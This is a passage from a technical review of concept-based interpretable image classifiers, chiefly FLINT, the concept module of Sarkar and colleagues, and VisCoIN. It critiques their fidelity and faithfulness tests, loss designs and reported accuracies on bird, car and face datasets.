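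Because g reads f's hidden layers, it can only use information that f has computed, which gives FLINT a partial defence against explanations that are wrong about f. But a hidden layer contains much more than the later layers use, so g, like a linear probe, may rely on information that does not affect f's answer. If every Red-headed Woodpecker in the training set is on a tree trunk, and the shared layers register both the red head and the bark, the later layers of f might rely on the bark while g relies on the red head. The two would agree on every such photograph, but the explanation "red head" would be wrong about f. The fidelity loss compares only their answers, so it would miss the difference without a photograph of, say, a woodpecker on a garden feeder.

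Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, show that agreement on the top class can be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. They built an explanation for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects, using the weights of the network's own last layer, so that it reproduced the network's output perfectly. Then they replaced the importance of each concept with a random number. The explanation still picked the same class as the network for 97.5% of images, although its ranking of the other classes was almost unrelated to the original (a correlation of 0.13, where a perfect explanation has 1). Each class had its own concept in this test, which makes it easy to get the top class right. FLINT's attributes serve several classes, so random weights would probably reduce agreement more, but Kumar and Ahuja tested only post-hoc methods.

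Papers outside image classification give similar warnings. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on language models, measures agreement on predictions separately from agreement on which inputs drive them, and treats a high score on the first with a low score on the second as a critical failure. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports simple models that closely matched a network's output but were much worse at its task. FLINT's FashionMNIST results show a milder version of this pattern, with g matching f on 91.5% of images but being 3.7 points less accurate.

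A direct test of FLINT would be to change the property an attribute stands for, such as by painting over the red head, and check whether f's output changes as the relevance score implies. Parekh and colleagues did not run such a test on f, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how to define faithfulness when the predictor and interpreter are separate.

### Deploying the interpreter

Parekh and colleagues answer this objection by offering the option to deploy g. The same network then produces the explanation and the decision, and its activations and fixed weights determine the class exactly. The predictor f contributes only useful hidden layers. The deployed model is also smaller, because g doesn't need the layers of f after the ones it reads.

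Deploying g instead of f lowers accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-10, 2.3 points on CUB and 3.7 on FashionMNIST. That seems an acceptable loss for most uses, but deploying g gives up FLINT's original idea of leaving the predictor unrestricted so that interpretability would not reduce accuracy. A deployed g is a bottleneck with learned concepts, and it can be less accurate than f for the same reason other bottlenecks can.

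Deploying g also doesn't settle what the attributes mean. A user can set "red-headed birds" to zero and recompute the species, which is not possible with f, but the edit makes sense only if the attribute's name is right. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt images without the attributes that FLINT had rated relevant. On CUB and on car photographs, g's confidence fell no more than when they removed random attributes, but on faces it fell clearly more.

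### Interpreters for networks that already exist

To explain an already trained network, FLINT freezes f, drops the classification loss and trains only g and the decoder. This leaves f's accuracy unchanged, but f's layers can no longer adapt to make interpretation easier.

Parekh and colleagues tried this on the ordinary networks from their main experiments:

| Dataset | Fidelity, trained together | Fidelity, predictor frozen |
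|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| QuickDraw | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Joint training raised fidelity noticeably only on CIFAR-10. Part of that difference may come from β, which the researchers had to halve for the frozen CIFAR-10 network to keep each attribute from corresponding to a single class. On the other three datasets, layers trained purely for accuracy already contained enough information for g to match f. Joint training may still produce clearer concepts, but the paper reports no survey of the frozen version to test this.

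### The missing comparison with labelled concepts

Parekh and colleagues compare FLINT with SENN and several other methods, but not with concept bottleneck models or concept whitening. They call those methods "not comparable" because the methods require annotated concepts for training. This is a fair point about training data. A bottleneck model on CUB learns from 112 concept labels for every species as well as the class, so a difference in accuracy could come from the labels rather than the design.

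Still, a user choosing between the two would want to know how much the labels help, and some comparisons don't require the methods to start on equal terms. Koh and colleagues had already used linear probes to test how well SENN's concepts predict those of radiologists, and the same test would work on FLINT's 180 bird attributes. It would show whether an attribute that looks like "red-headed birds" in three photographs per species matches the annotators' labels on the other photographs. The published accuracies can't replace this test because Koh and colleagues used an Inception-v3 on CUB, while FLINT used a ResNet-18.

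## A comparison on one backbone: the concept module of Sarkar and colleagues

In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) tested a module that attaches to an ordinary classifier. "Ante-hoc" means that the network learns during training to produce explanations for its predictions. The module's design is similar to FLINT's, and it can train with or without concept labels. Parekh and colleagues call it FLAEM in their 2024 follow-up to FLINT. Sarkar and colleagues compared it with SENN and a concept bottleneck model, using a ResNet-18 backbone for all three.

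### One set of features, two classifiers

The backbone turns an image x into a list of features, and its last layer computes a class prediction f(x) from them. The module adds a concept encoder, a single fully connected layer that turns the same features into concept values ψ(x). Another fully connected layer, s, predicts the class from the concept values alone, and a decoder, discarded after training, rebuilds the image from them. Users deploy f, as in FLINT, and f does not use the concept values.

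The full loss has five terms:

total loss = L_C + α L_R + β L_F + μ L_E + γ L_SS

| Term | What it penalises | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| L_C | Difference between f(x) and the true class | Any classifier |
| L_R | Difference between the rebuilt image and the original | SENN, FLINT |
| L_F | Difference between s(ψ(x)) and f(x) | FLINT's fidelity to output |
| L_E | Difference between the concept values and their annotations | Concept bottleneck models |
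| L_SS | Errors in predicting how far the image has been rotated | Self-supervised learning |

Without concept labels, μ is zero and the first three loss terms make the module a learned interpreter much like FLINT's. Its loss lacks FLINT's entropy terms, so it doesn't directly encourage concise explanations or diverse concepts. With labels, L_E trains each concept value to match an annotation, as in a bottleneck model. But the deployed prediction still comes from the backbone, so the labelled version is closer to a multitask network with an extra classifier on its concept outputs.

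In the paper's supplement, the weights are 0.0001 for reconstruction, 0.1 for fidelity, 1 for concept labels and 0.1 for rotation. The reconstruction term isn't necessarily negligible, since a squared error summed over all of an image's pixels can be large.

### Concepts that copy classes

Sarkar and colleagues' concept encoder reads the last features before the output. FLINT's attributes copied the classes when its interpreter read layers too close to the output, and the same could happen here. A standard ResNet-18 computes its class scores as weighted sums of these features, so a concept encoder with at least as many concepts as classes can compute the same scores, and s can pass them on unchanged. The two classifiers would then always agree, and each concept would duplicate a class. When there are no labels, only the reconstruction loss discourages this solution.

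The fidelity figures fit this account. Without labels, s agreed with f on 99.1% of CIFAR-10 images (10 concepts for 10 classes), 97.8% on the animal dataset AwA2 (85 for 50) and 97.5% on CUB (312 for 200). Agreement dropped to 90.2% on ImageNet, where the module had only 100 concepts for 1,000 classes and couldn't copy every class. ImageNet is also the hardest of the four datasets, which may explain part of the drop.

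Sarkar and colleagues observed that each CIFAR-10 concept captured features of a single class, and attributed this to how little the classes have in common. They also trained versions with 5 and 15 concepts. With 15, two concepts responded to horses, two to trucks and two to cars, and one responded to deer, which had no concept in the smaller versions. Accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.7% in all versions, as one would expect when the backbone makes the prediction. On ImageNet, where classes had to share concepts, one concept covered tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat.

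A small user study has the same weakness. Ten people saw five images for each concept and chose the closest description from a list. Agreement was 90% to 100% on five CIFAR-10 concepts and 50% to 100% on the ImageNet ones. But the lists mixed class names such as "dog" and "swan" with properties such as "round", so a participant could score well by recognising the animal. Concepts that copy classes would therefore be expected to produce high agreement.

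### Rotation as a substitute for labels

Annotating concepts is expensive, whereas self-supervised learning trains networks on labels that come from the data itself. Sarkar and colleagues rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train an additional classifier to predict the angle from the concept values. Earlier methods usually attached such a classifier to the network's general features. Attaching it to the concepts makes them encode information about the image's structure, such as whether a dog's legs are below its body.

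However, rotation is a poor substitute for a label. The value for "red head" should stay the same when the image is rotated, but the model can predict the angle only if some concept values change with it. The loss therefore favours orientation-sensitive concepts, and people still have to work out what each one means.

The effects on accuracy were small:

| Dataset | Backbone, without rotation | Backbone, with rotation | Concepts alone, without rotation | Concepts alone, with rotation |
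|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 91.28% | 90.86% | 90.93% |
| ImageNet | 65.09% | 64.84% | 58.73% | 60.28% |
| AwA2 | 81.04% | 79.89% | 79.29% | 79.77% |
| CUB | 63.05% | 61.93% | 61.49% | 61.81% |

With rotation, the backbone became slightly less accurate on every dataset, while the classifier that sees only the concepts became slightly more accurate. The largest gain, on ImageNet, is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the accuracy without rotation as 59.73%, which would reduce the gain from 1.55 points to 0.55. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that rotation improves the quality of the concepts, but the results support this only in that the concepts predict the class a little better.

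More recent self-supervised work learns concepts that already have names. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses a vision-language model to propose concepts in words for unlabelled images. A self-supervised score measures how well each concept describes its image and distinguishes that image from others. Training on these scores improves the concepts that the model proposes.

### Accuracy with and without the backbone

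Sarkar and colleagues tested the labelled version on two datasets. AwA2 is a successor to Lampert and colleagues' animal dataset, with 37,322 images, 50 classes and 85 attributes. The other is CUB, with 312 attributes. The unlabelled version had the same number of concepts on each. This table combines the accuracy of the deployed backbone with the accuracy of s, which sees only the concepts:

| Dataset | SENN | Bottleneck | Module without labels: backbone | Module without labels: concepts alone | Module with labels: backbone | Module with labels: concepts alone |
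|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.50% | – | 91.68% | 90.86% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 58.55% | – | 65.09% | 59.73% | – | – |
| AwA2 | 76.41% | 81.61% | 81.04% | 79.29% | 85.70% | 83.30% |
| CUB | 58.81% | 64.17% | 63.05% | 61.49% | 65.28% | 62.59% |

Judged by its backbone's predictions, the module beats SENN on every dataset, and with concept labels it also beats the bottleneck. But the backbone's predictions, unlike the bottleneck's, don't have to pass through the concepts, an advantage that Koh and colleagues' multitask network also had. A fairer comparison uses the predictions of s, which are made from the concepts. The module then leads the bottleneck by 1.7 points on AwA2 but trails it by 1.6 on CUB, and its lead over SENN on ImageNet shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.2 (or 0.2, using the paper's other figure).

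Sarkar and colleagues nevertheless write that their method "consistently outperforms" the baselines on every measure of explanation quality, including the accuracy of s. They call this accuracy faithfulness, but it measures only how well the concepts predict the true class, not whether the deployed prediction depends on them. Concepts that were just copies of the backbone's class scores would do very well on it.

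The same measure favours the module over post-hoc methods. On CUB, LIME scored 27.7%, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a class score, scored 43.5%. To test these methods, the researchers modified each image according to the explanation and passed it back through the classifier. They had not trained the classifier on such images, but they had trained s for exactly the task on which they tested it.

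The table provides the comparison that FLINT lacked, because the two versions of the module differ mainly in whether they use labels. With labels, accuracy from concepts alone was 4.0 points higher on AwA2 and 1.1 points higher on CUB. So matching human annotations didn't reduce the module's accuracy here, although the gain on CUB is too small to mean much.

The baselines also raise doubts. Sarkar and colleagues report SENN results for CUB, on which Koh and colleagues had run out of memory, and for ImageNet, without explaining how they handled the stability penalty on large images. Their tables also have no ResNet-18 trained without the module, so they don't show how much the extra losses reduce accuracy. With a ResNet-50, the module reached 66.1% on ImageNet, while the unconstrained ResNet-50 in the Q-SENN experiments reached 76.1%. The training procedures may differ, but a ten-point gap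 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the module reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Which CUB?

Sarkar and colleagues describe CUB as having 6,033 images and cite the report on the 2010 version. But they give it 312 attributes per image, the number Caltech lists for the 2011 version. Either their description mixes the two versions or they combined data from both.

If they used the 2010 images with the split in TensorFlow's catalogue, they had 3,000 photographs for training, or 15 per species, and 3,033 for testing. An accuracy near 64% on that test set would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gaps of 1.1 and 1.6 points between the labelled module and the bottleneck could be largely chance. Saralajew and colleagues also warn against reading much into differences in CUB accuracy, because the annotations are so imprecise.

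These CUB figures aren't comparable with the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck achieved, because that model used the 2011 photographs, a different backbone and only 112 attributes. The bottleneck's 64.17% here therefore doesn't mean that their result failed to replicate.

Parekh and colleagues found that the code released by Sarkar and colleagues differs from the design in the paper. It uses a classifier similar to a ResNet-101 and takes the output of the last convolutional layer as the concepts. When Parekh and colleagues reran it on the 2011 version of CUB, it scored 51.76%.

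### Matching unlabelled concepts to annotations

Sarkar and colleagues test whether the concepts match human ones by measuring "explanation error", the L2 distance between the concept values and the annotations (the square root of the summed squared differences).

| Model | AwA2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| SENN | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| Bottleneck | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Module without labels | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Module with labels | 0.89 | 1.14 |

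The distance is a reasonable measure for the two models trained with labels, because their training assigns each value to an attribute. But a concept learned without labels can end up in any position. For example, the third value might track long necks while the third annotation is for stripes. The distance is therefore meaningful only after concepts are paired with attributes, and the paper describes no procedure for pairing them.

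Suppose an animal has the annotations (1, 0, 0). A model that detects all three attributes perfectly but stores them in a different order might output (0, 1, 0), which is a distance of 1.41 from the annotations. A model that outputs 0.33 for every attribute of every animal has a distance of only 0.82, although it has learned nothing. Without a matching step, SENN's higher error may therefore reflect the order or size of its values.

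The sizes of the errors are also puzzling. One wrong yes-or-no attribute adds 1 to the squared distance, so an error of 1.29 over 312 attributes would amount to fewer than two mistakes per bird. A model trained without the annotations could hardly be that accurate. Sarkar and colleagues must have scaled the distances, but they don't explain how.

Sarkar and colleagues directly match unlabelled concepts to labelled ones only by eye. Their supplement shows the images that most strongly activate five unlabelled concepts next to those for five labelled ones. One unlabelled concept resembles "long neck" on AwA2, and another resembles "red wing" on CUB. These matches are plausible, but a few selected examples can't establish how many of the 85 concepts in AwA2 or the 312 in CUB have a counterpart. The matching test that De Santis and colleagues later used for LCBM would have measured this.

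### Setting strong concepts to zero

The last test is meant to show that the concepts matter to the decision. Sarkar and colleagues scale the concept values to between 0 and 1, set every value above a threshold to 0, and predict the class again from the altered values. They interpret lower accuracy afterwards as a sign of more faithful concepts.

| Model | AwA2 before | AwA2 after | CUB before | CUB after |
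|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 76.41% | 61.39% | 58.81% | 47.22% |
| Bottleneck | 81.61% | 40.29% | 64.17% | 36.11% |
| Module without labels, concepts alone | 79.29% | 37.61% | 61.49% | 34.38% |
| Module with labels, concepts alone | 83.30% | 35.92% | 62.59% | 32.59% |

SENN lost the least accuracy, which fits Parekh and colleagues' finding that shuffling its concepts had little effect on its predictions. The module ended with the lowest accuracy, but the paper compares only the final accuracies, not the drops. On CUB, the unlabelled module's accuracy fell by 27.1 points and the bottleneck's by 28.1, so measured by the drop, the bottleneck depended slightly more on its concepts.

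The test alters the classifier that people would use in SENN and the bottleneck, but it alters only s in the module. The backbone never receives the concept values, so its accuracy on CUB would stay at 65.28% even if every concept were set to zero. As with FLINT's shuffling test, a large drop shows only that the concept-based classifier uses its concepts.

The paper also gives no value for the threshold and no result for removing the same number of concepts at random. A model with more values above the threshold loses more of its input, so its accuracy may fall further for that reason alone. The test selects concepts by value, not by weight, so it can remove a concept with a high value that hardly affects the predicted class.

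Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests more generally. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, because other values can carry the same information. It can also produce combinations of values that no real image would, and a network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. For example, an animal with none of its strong attributes is unlike anything in the training data.

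Users who want their edits to affect the answer can deploy s in place of the backbone, as they can with FLINT's interpreter. On CUB, the labelled module's accuracy would then be 62.59%, which is lower than the plain bottleneck's. The plain bottleneck also trains faster because it has no decoder. It takes 4.2 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 6.9 for the module and 11.3 for SENN.

The decoder matters most when there are no labels. Without it, the CIFAR-10 concepts had no visible common pattern, although accuracy was slightly higher. *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian, 2024), a later paper from the same group, adds a network trained to distinguish real images from those generated from the concepts, which pushes the generated images to look more realistic.

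## VisCoIN: concepts that must show up in generated images

SENN, FLINT and the module by Sarkar and colleagues all train a decoder to rebuild images from concept values, but they make little use of it to show people what a concept means. VisCoIN, the 2024 successor to FLINT by Parekh and colleagues, replaces the decoder with a pretrained image generator and uses the generated images to explain the concepts.

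### Why large photographs are harder

In a large photograph, a concept usually responds to a local colour, texture or shape. FLINT illustrates each concept with the training images that activate it most strongly and with optimised images, but Parekh and colleagues argue that neither isolates this feature. Several photographs of one species share a head, a beak and often a background, and any of these could have raised the concept's activation. The optimised images are full of repeated patterns, and it is hard to see a head in the one for a bird concept that the researchers call "yellow-colored head".

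Earlier evidence supports the complaint about optimised images more than the one about photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski (2020) showed people reference images for a network feature and asked them which of two new images activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with natural ones.

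Both figures may be too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a similar two-choice test but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones that carried almost no information. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50, probably by ruling out the wrong answer.

In a second test without this shortcut, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, plus an optimised image. They then clicked where the feature appeared in a new photograph. The best of six models had a median score of 86, where chance is 50. So people can locate many features in large photographs without a generator, at least with the help of heatmaps. Optimised images have also improved since FLINT. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) produced images that were easier to understand than those from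 an earlier leading method.

### From concept values to a generator

VisCoIN's main experiments use a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images realistic. In a well-structured latent space, moving the vector in a suitable direction changes a recognisable feature of the image, such as a bird's colour.

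Garg and colleagues had already added a GAN to Sarkar and colleagues' module, but they trained it together with the classifier, tested it only on the tiny CIFAR images, and used it to improve accuracy rather than to display concepts. VisCoIN keeps the generator fixed, which avoids the difficulty of training a GAN and a classifier at once. It also keeps a pretrained classifier f fixed and trains three smaller networks:

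1. A concept network Ψ reads three hidden layers of f and outputs a small map of non-negative numbers for each concept.
2. A linear classifier takes the largest number in each map, multiplies it by a constant weight for each class and computes the class prediction g(x).
3. A concept translator Ω turns the concept maps, written Φ(x), into a latent vector for the generator G.

The rebuilt image is then

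x̃ = G(Ω(Φ(x)))

Parekh and colleagues call the new requirement viewability. The rebuilt image must be good enough for a person to recognise the original in it and to relate changes in the rebuilt image to features of the original. Users deploy g rather than f.

The formula leaves out one component of the main experiments. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, takes 14 latent vectors ordered from coarse structure to fine detail. The concepts alone did not rebuild photographs well enough, so Ψ also outputs a second, unconstrained list of numbers, which sets the first three and the last two vectors. The class prediction doesn't use this list, so the list doesn't interfere with interventions on the class. But some of the rebuilt image comes from this list rather than the concepts, so a good likeness doesn't prove that the concepts describe the whole bird.

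### The losses

The fidelity-to-output loss is similar to FLINT's, with CE standing for cross-entropy, which is high when one network gives a low probability to the class that the other favours:

L_of = α CE(g(x), f(x))

The reconstruction loss has four terms:

L_rec = ‖x̃ − x‖₂² + ‖x̃ − x‖₁ + β LPIPS(x̃, x) + γ CE(f(x̃), f(x))

The first two terms measure the squared and absolute pixel differences. Pixel error alone favours blur, because when the decoder can't place a stripe exactly, a grey average gives a lower error than a sharp stripe in the wrong place. The third term, LPIPS, measures perceptual distance by comparing the two images' activations in a pretrained network, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts. The last term encourages f to classify the rebuilt image as it classified the original.

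The remaining terms regularise the concepts and the latent vector w:

L_reg = δ ‖Φ(x)‖₁ + L_orth + ‖w − w̄‖₂²

The first is an L1 penalty, which keeps most concept values low. The orthogonality term L_orth pushes the weights of different concepts in the last layer of Ψ towards being perpendicular, so that the concepts depend on different features. Parekh and colleagues added it partly because several concepts for the same class tended to capture the same thing. It constrains only the weights, so the values of two concepts can still rise and fall together if the features they depend on do. The final term keeps w close to the generator's average latent vector w̄.

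VisCoIN omits FLINT's entropy terms, so its explanations are longer. A CUB species has an average of 27.1 VisCoIN concepts with a relevance above 0.2, compared with 10.2 for FLINT. The researchers prioritized reconstruction and argue that too much compression makes concepts resemble class scores. Their concern is reasonable, since FLINT's attributes did sometimes copy the classes, but 27 concepts per species is a lot to inspect.

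### Multiplying one value by four

To display a concept, the user picks an image for which it is relevant, multiplies its value by a factor λ, leaves the other concepts alone and generates the image again. A factor of 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, 0 removes the concept, and 4 exaggerates it. If the translator is a single linear layer and each concept is treated as one number, the latent vector moves along a straight line:

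w(λ) = w(1) + (λ − 1) φₖ(x) vₖ

Here φₖ(x) is the value of concept k, and vₖ is the direction in latent space that the translator learned for it. With λ = 4, the latent vector moves by three times the concept's original contribution.

For a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, raising one concept, which the researchers named "red-eye", made the bird's red eye larger. QPM uses the same feature to distinguish that species from the Shiny Cowbird. Other concepts changed a bird's blue upper parts or a car's radiator grille.

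Each picture takes one pass through the generator, whereas the FLINT images in the comparison took 1,000 optimisation steps. Factors up to 3 or 4 gave reliable results, but higher ones can push the latent vector too far from the average. Subtracting the original reconstruction from the exaggerated one helps locate the change, but simple subtraction can miss a concept that darkens the image, such as black feathers.

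### Accuracy and reconstruction

Parekh and colleagues tested VisCoIN on the 2011 version of CUB, on Stanford Cars (196 car models) and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces that the model had to classify as young or old. VisCoIN and FLINT used the same frozen ResNet-50 and the same number of concepts (256 for birds and cars, 64 for faces). FLAEM, the module by Sarkar and colleagues, used a different backbone, so its accuracy is not comparable with theirs.

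| Dataset | Unconstrained network | VisCoIN | FLINT's interpreter | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 80.56% | 79.44% | 77.2% | 51.76% |
| Stanford Cars | 82.28% | 79.89% | 75.95% | 50.02% |
| CelebA-HQ | 87.71% | 87.71% | 87.25% | 88.18% |

On CUB, VisCoIN is only 1.1 points less accurate than the unconstrained network. Its lead over FLINT may not come entirely from making concepts viewable, because half of every VisCoIN training batch consisted of generated images, and the paper does not mention such images for FLINT. With a vision transformer as f, VisCoIN reached 85.86% on CUB and the unconstrained network reached 86.66%.

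The number of concepts hardly affects accuracy. VisCoIN still classified 78.91% of the birds correctly with 64 concepts instead of 256, too few to give each of the 200 species its own. But the perceptual distance rose from 0.545 to 0.624. VisCoIN therefore needs most of its concepts to generate the images and could classify the birds with far fewer.

The next table compares the rebuilt CUB images with the originals. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images using features from a pretrained network. Lower is better on all three measures.

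| Measure on CUB | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared pixel error | 0.161 | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | 0.545 | 0.712 | 0.750 |
| FID | 15.85 | 53.16 | 51.15 |

FLINT's decoder and VisCoIN each score best on the measure they are trained to minimise, which is pixel error for FLINT and, directly, LPIPS for VisCoIN. FLAEM's decoder also minimises pixel error, but it is simpler than FLINT's and has the highest pixel error of the three. FID can mislead here. With 64 concepts, VisCoIN's FID improved to 6.3 even though its LPIPS got worse, presumably because the generator produced realistic birds that looked less like the ones in the photographs. The researchers therefore relied mainly on LPIPS to choose their settings.

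### Whether a concept changes every image in the same way

A display is useful only if raising a concept's activation has a similar effect on different images. To measure this consistency, Parekh and colleagues took 100 images that strongly activated a concept and generated two versions of each, one with the activation set to zero and one with it set to twice its highest value among those images. They trained a linear classifier on hidden features of f to tell the two versions apart, then tested it on pairs made from new photographs.

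On CUB, the average accuracy across concepts was 85.0% for VisCoIN, 72.6% for FLINT and 55.6% for FLAEM, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied less between VisCoIN's concepts, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points against 18 for FLINT.

A second test used CUB's 312 attributes. The researchers trained a network to predict them and recorded which ones became more likely when they raised a concept from zero to three times its maximum. For each concept, they took the attribute that rose most reliably. Its predicted probability rose by more than 0.1 in an average of 64.4% of the relevant images for VisCoIN and 39.6% for FLINT. This partly fills a gap in the original FLINT paper, which never compared its attributes with CUB's annotations. But the score uses only the best match out of 312, so a concept isn't penalized for changing several attributes at once.

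Both tests also depend on the decoder. If FLINT's decoder produces a blurred bird whatever the concept values are, the two versions will look alike even if the concept is coherent. The FashionMNIST results suggest that decoder quality matters. An ordinary decoder can reproduce that dataset's small grey images of clothing well, and FLINT's consistency on it was 96.2%, slightly above the 94.3% of a VisCoIN with a simpler generator.

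### Removing concepts and redrawing the image

The faithfulness test checks whether the concepts that an explanation names carry information that matters for the class. It has four steps:

1. Rebuild the image from all its concept values and record the probability that g gives to the class it predicted for the original photograph.
2. Set every concept with a relevance above a threshold to zero.
3. Generate the image again and run g on it.
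4. Subtract the new probability from the old one.

For example, if the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the score is 0.25. The results below are medians over 1,000 test images, with a relevance threshold of 0.1.

| Dataset | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.251 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.161 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.267 | 0.254 | 0.091 | 0.030 |

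Parekh and colleagues conclude that VisCoIN's concepts are much more faithful on the complex datasets, where FLINT and FLAEM do no better than random removal. Removing the same number of VisCoIN's concepts at random had little effect, so the relevance scores identify concepts that change the class-related content of the picture.

The near-zero score for FLINT is much weaker evidence. In another table in the paper, g classified only 4.5% of FLINT's rebuilt CUB images correctly, compared with 58% of VisCoIN's. If g gives the original class a probability of 0.01 on the rebuilt image, removing concepts can't lower that probability by more than 0.01, however much g depends on them. The random baseline isn't a fair comparison for FLINT either, because it removes as many concepts as VisCoIN's test does and apparently uses VisCoIN's generator. A fair baseline would remove random FLINT attributes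 and redraw the image with FLINT's own decoder.

An ablation of VisCoIN supports the same conclusion. Without the class-agreement term (γ = 0), faithfulness on CUB at a threshold of 0.2 fell from 0.146 to 0.001, although the rebuilt images were slightly closer to the originals. So even a strong generator fails this test unless it is trained to draw what f needs to recognise the class, and FLINT's decoder is not. On faces, with only two classes, FLINT scored almost as well as VisCoIN at a threshold of 0.1 and better at 0.2 (0.201 against 0.171).

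The earlier shuffling test left little doubt that FLINT's g uses its attributes. The new test shows that pictures from FLINT's decoder can't show this on large photographs. That is a shortcoming in a system that people are supposed to understand through pictures, but it doesn't mean the concepts are unfaithful.

A high faithfulness score is also ambiguous. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased faithfulness to 0.236 but made the reconstructions visibly worse. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the generator may then add spurious features that the classifier picks up. The image would score well even though a person could see less of the original bird in it.

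### Concepts that change two features

Some VisCoIN concepts change more than one feature of an image. On faces, raising one concept increased both squinting and the beard. In a version with an older generator, ProgressiveGAN, one concept controlled both smiling and long hair. That version still scored higher than the main one on consistency (93.8% against 85.5%) and faithfulness (0.37 against 0.171), possibly because its edits were stronger. Neither measure penalises a concept for combining features, as long as it does so every time.

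The picture also doesn't show why the squint and the beard appear together. The concept may respond to both in photographs, or it may respond only to squints while the generator adds a beard because the two often occur together in its training data. A user would have to check the concept's value on photographs of clean-shaven people who squint to find out.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, face the same problem in medical images. A large edit may alter correlated features, and a small one may be too faint to see. They generate edits of several sizes, mark the regions that change most in each, and keep the regions marked in enough of the edits. This narrows down where a concept is but wouldn't separate two features in the same place.

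### Dependence on a generator for the domain

VisCoIN can only show what its generator can produce. If the generator never produces a certain kind of beak, the images may not reveal a concept that detects it. Each of the three main datasets contains a single kind of subject and needed a suitable generator. A generator for faces was already available. Adapting a generator trained on ImageNet to produce birds took 21 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers did not test VisCoIN on a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

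Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, cover a much wider range of subjects. Parekh and colleagues did not use them because it was still difficult to find directions in their latent spaces that change only one meaningful thing. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) does use them to explain existing classifiers, arguing that GANs are often limited to one domain and typically need new training for each classifier. It describes possible image changes in words and uses a text-to-image diffusion model to find those that most affect the classifier.

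### The case for pictures

Many recent bottleneck models use language and vision models to name their concepts. Parekh and colleagues argue that pictures are still needed because a name doesn't show what the model detects, and some of the generated names, such as "loyal" for a dog, describe nothing visible. They also expect specialists, such as factory staff looking for defects, to find pictures quicker to use. In driving or medicine, a picture can show which part of the scene activated "red light", which is cumbersome to put into words.

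These arguments are plausible, but the paper has no user study to support them. The researchers say that a fair comparison would need words and pictures for the same concepts in the same model, and they leave that comparison for future work. They still name VisCoIN's concepts by hand from the pictures, as they did with FLINT.

Realistic pictures might even make people too confident. Colin and colleagues tested six models, and people described DINOv2's features most confidently but were worst at locating them. Older displays, which show only real images, can also work. De Santis and colleagues used them with 72 participants, who picked the image that completed a set up to 64 percentage points more often with LCBM than with BotCL. Both models used the same kind of display, so the gain came from better concepts.

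### Generators with labelled concepts

Parekh and colleagues proposed extending VisCoIN to labelled concepts, and several later systems combine such concepts with generators. Fang and colleagues compute labelled concepts directly from StyleGAN latent vectors, so the prediction and the image come from the same representation without a translator. On skin photographs, their average F1 score for concepts was 63%, matching the best competing method, which was additionally trained on annotated locations. On chest x-rays it was 39%, the same as for a plain bottleneck model. StyleGAN's latent vectors predicted the skin concepts better than those of a diffusion-based autoencoder. The researchers judged by eye whether the highlighted regions were more precise than those of other methods.

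In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) place a concept bottleneck inside a diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the photograph while a mask confines the changes to the relevant regions. On CelebA faces, the edits changed the prediction at least as often as edits from methods that use a separate classifier, and stayed closer to the original photograph.

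If a concept has a label, researchers can check whether editing it changes the image in the way the label describes. They can't do this with VisCoIN's concepts, which are unnamed. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) insert a bottleneck into a frozen generator to control the images it produces, not to classify photographs. Their concepts are named and their training loss rewards successful edits, but changing a concept still had the intended effect only about 47% of the time. The rate was 26% for an earlier model trained from scratch.

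*ProDG* (2026) visualizes concepts without labels and does not require a generator specific to each domain. It starts from a trained classifier and adjusts the text input of a frozen image generator until the generated images strongly activate one concept, without using the classifier's training data. This produces a set of typical images for each concept. These images are new, whereas VisCoIN displays edits of the photograph that the user wants explained.

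## Bottlenecks whose concepts are named by language and vision models

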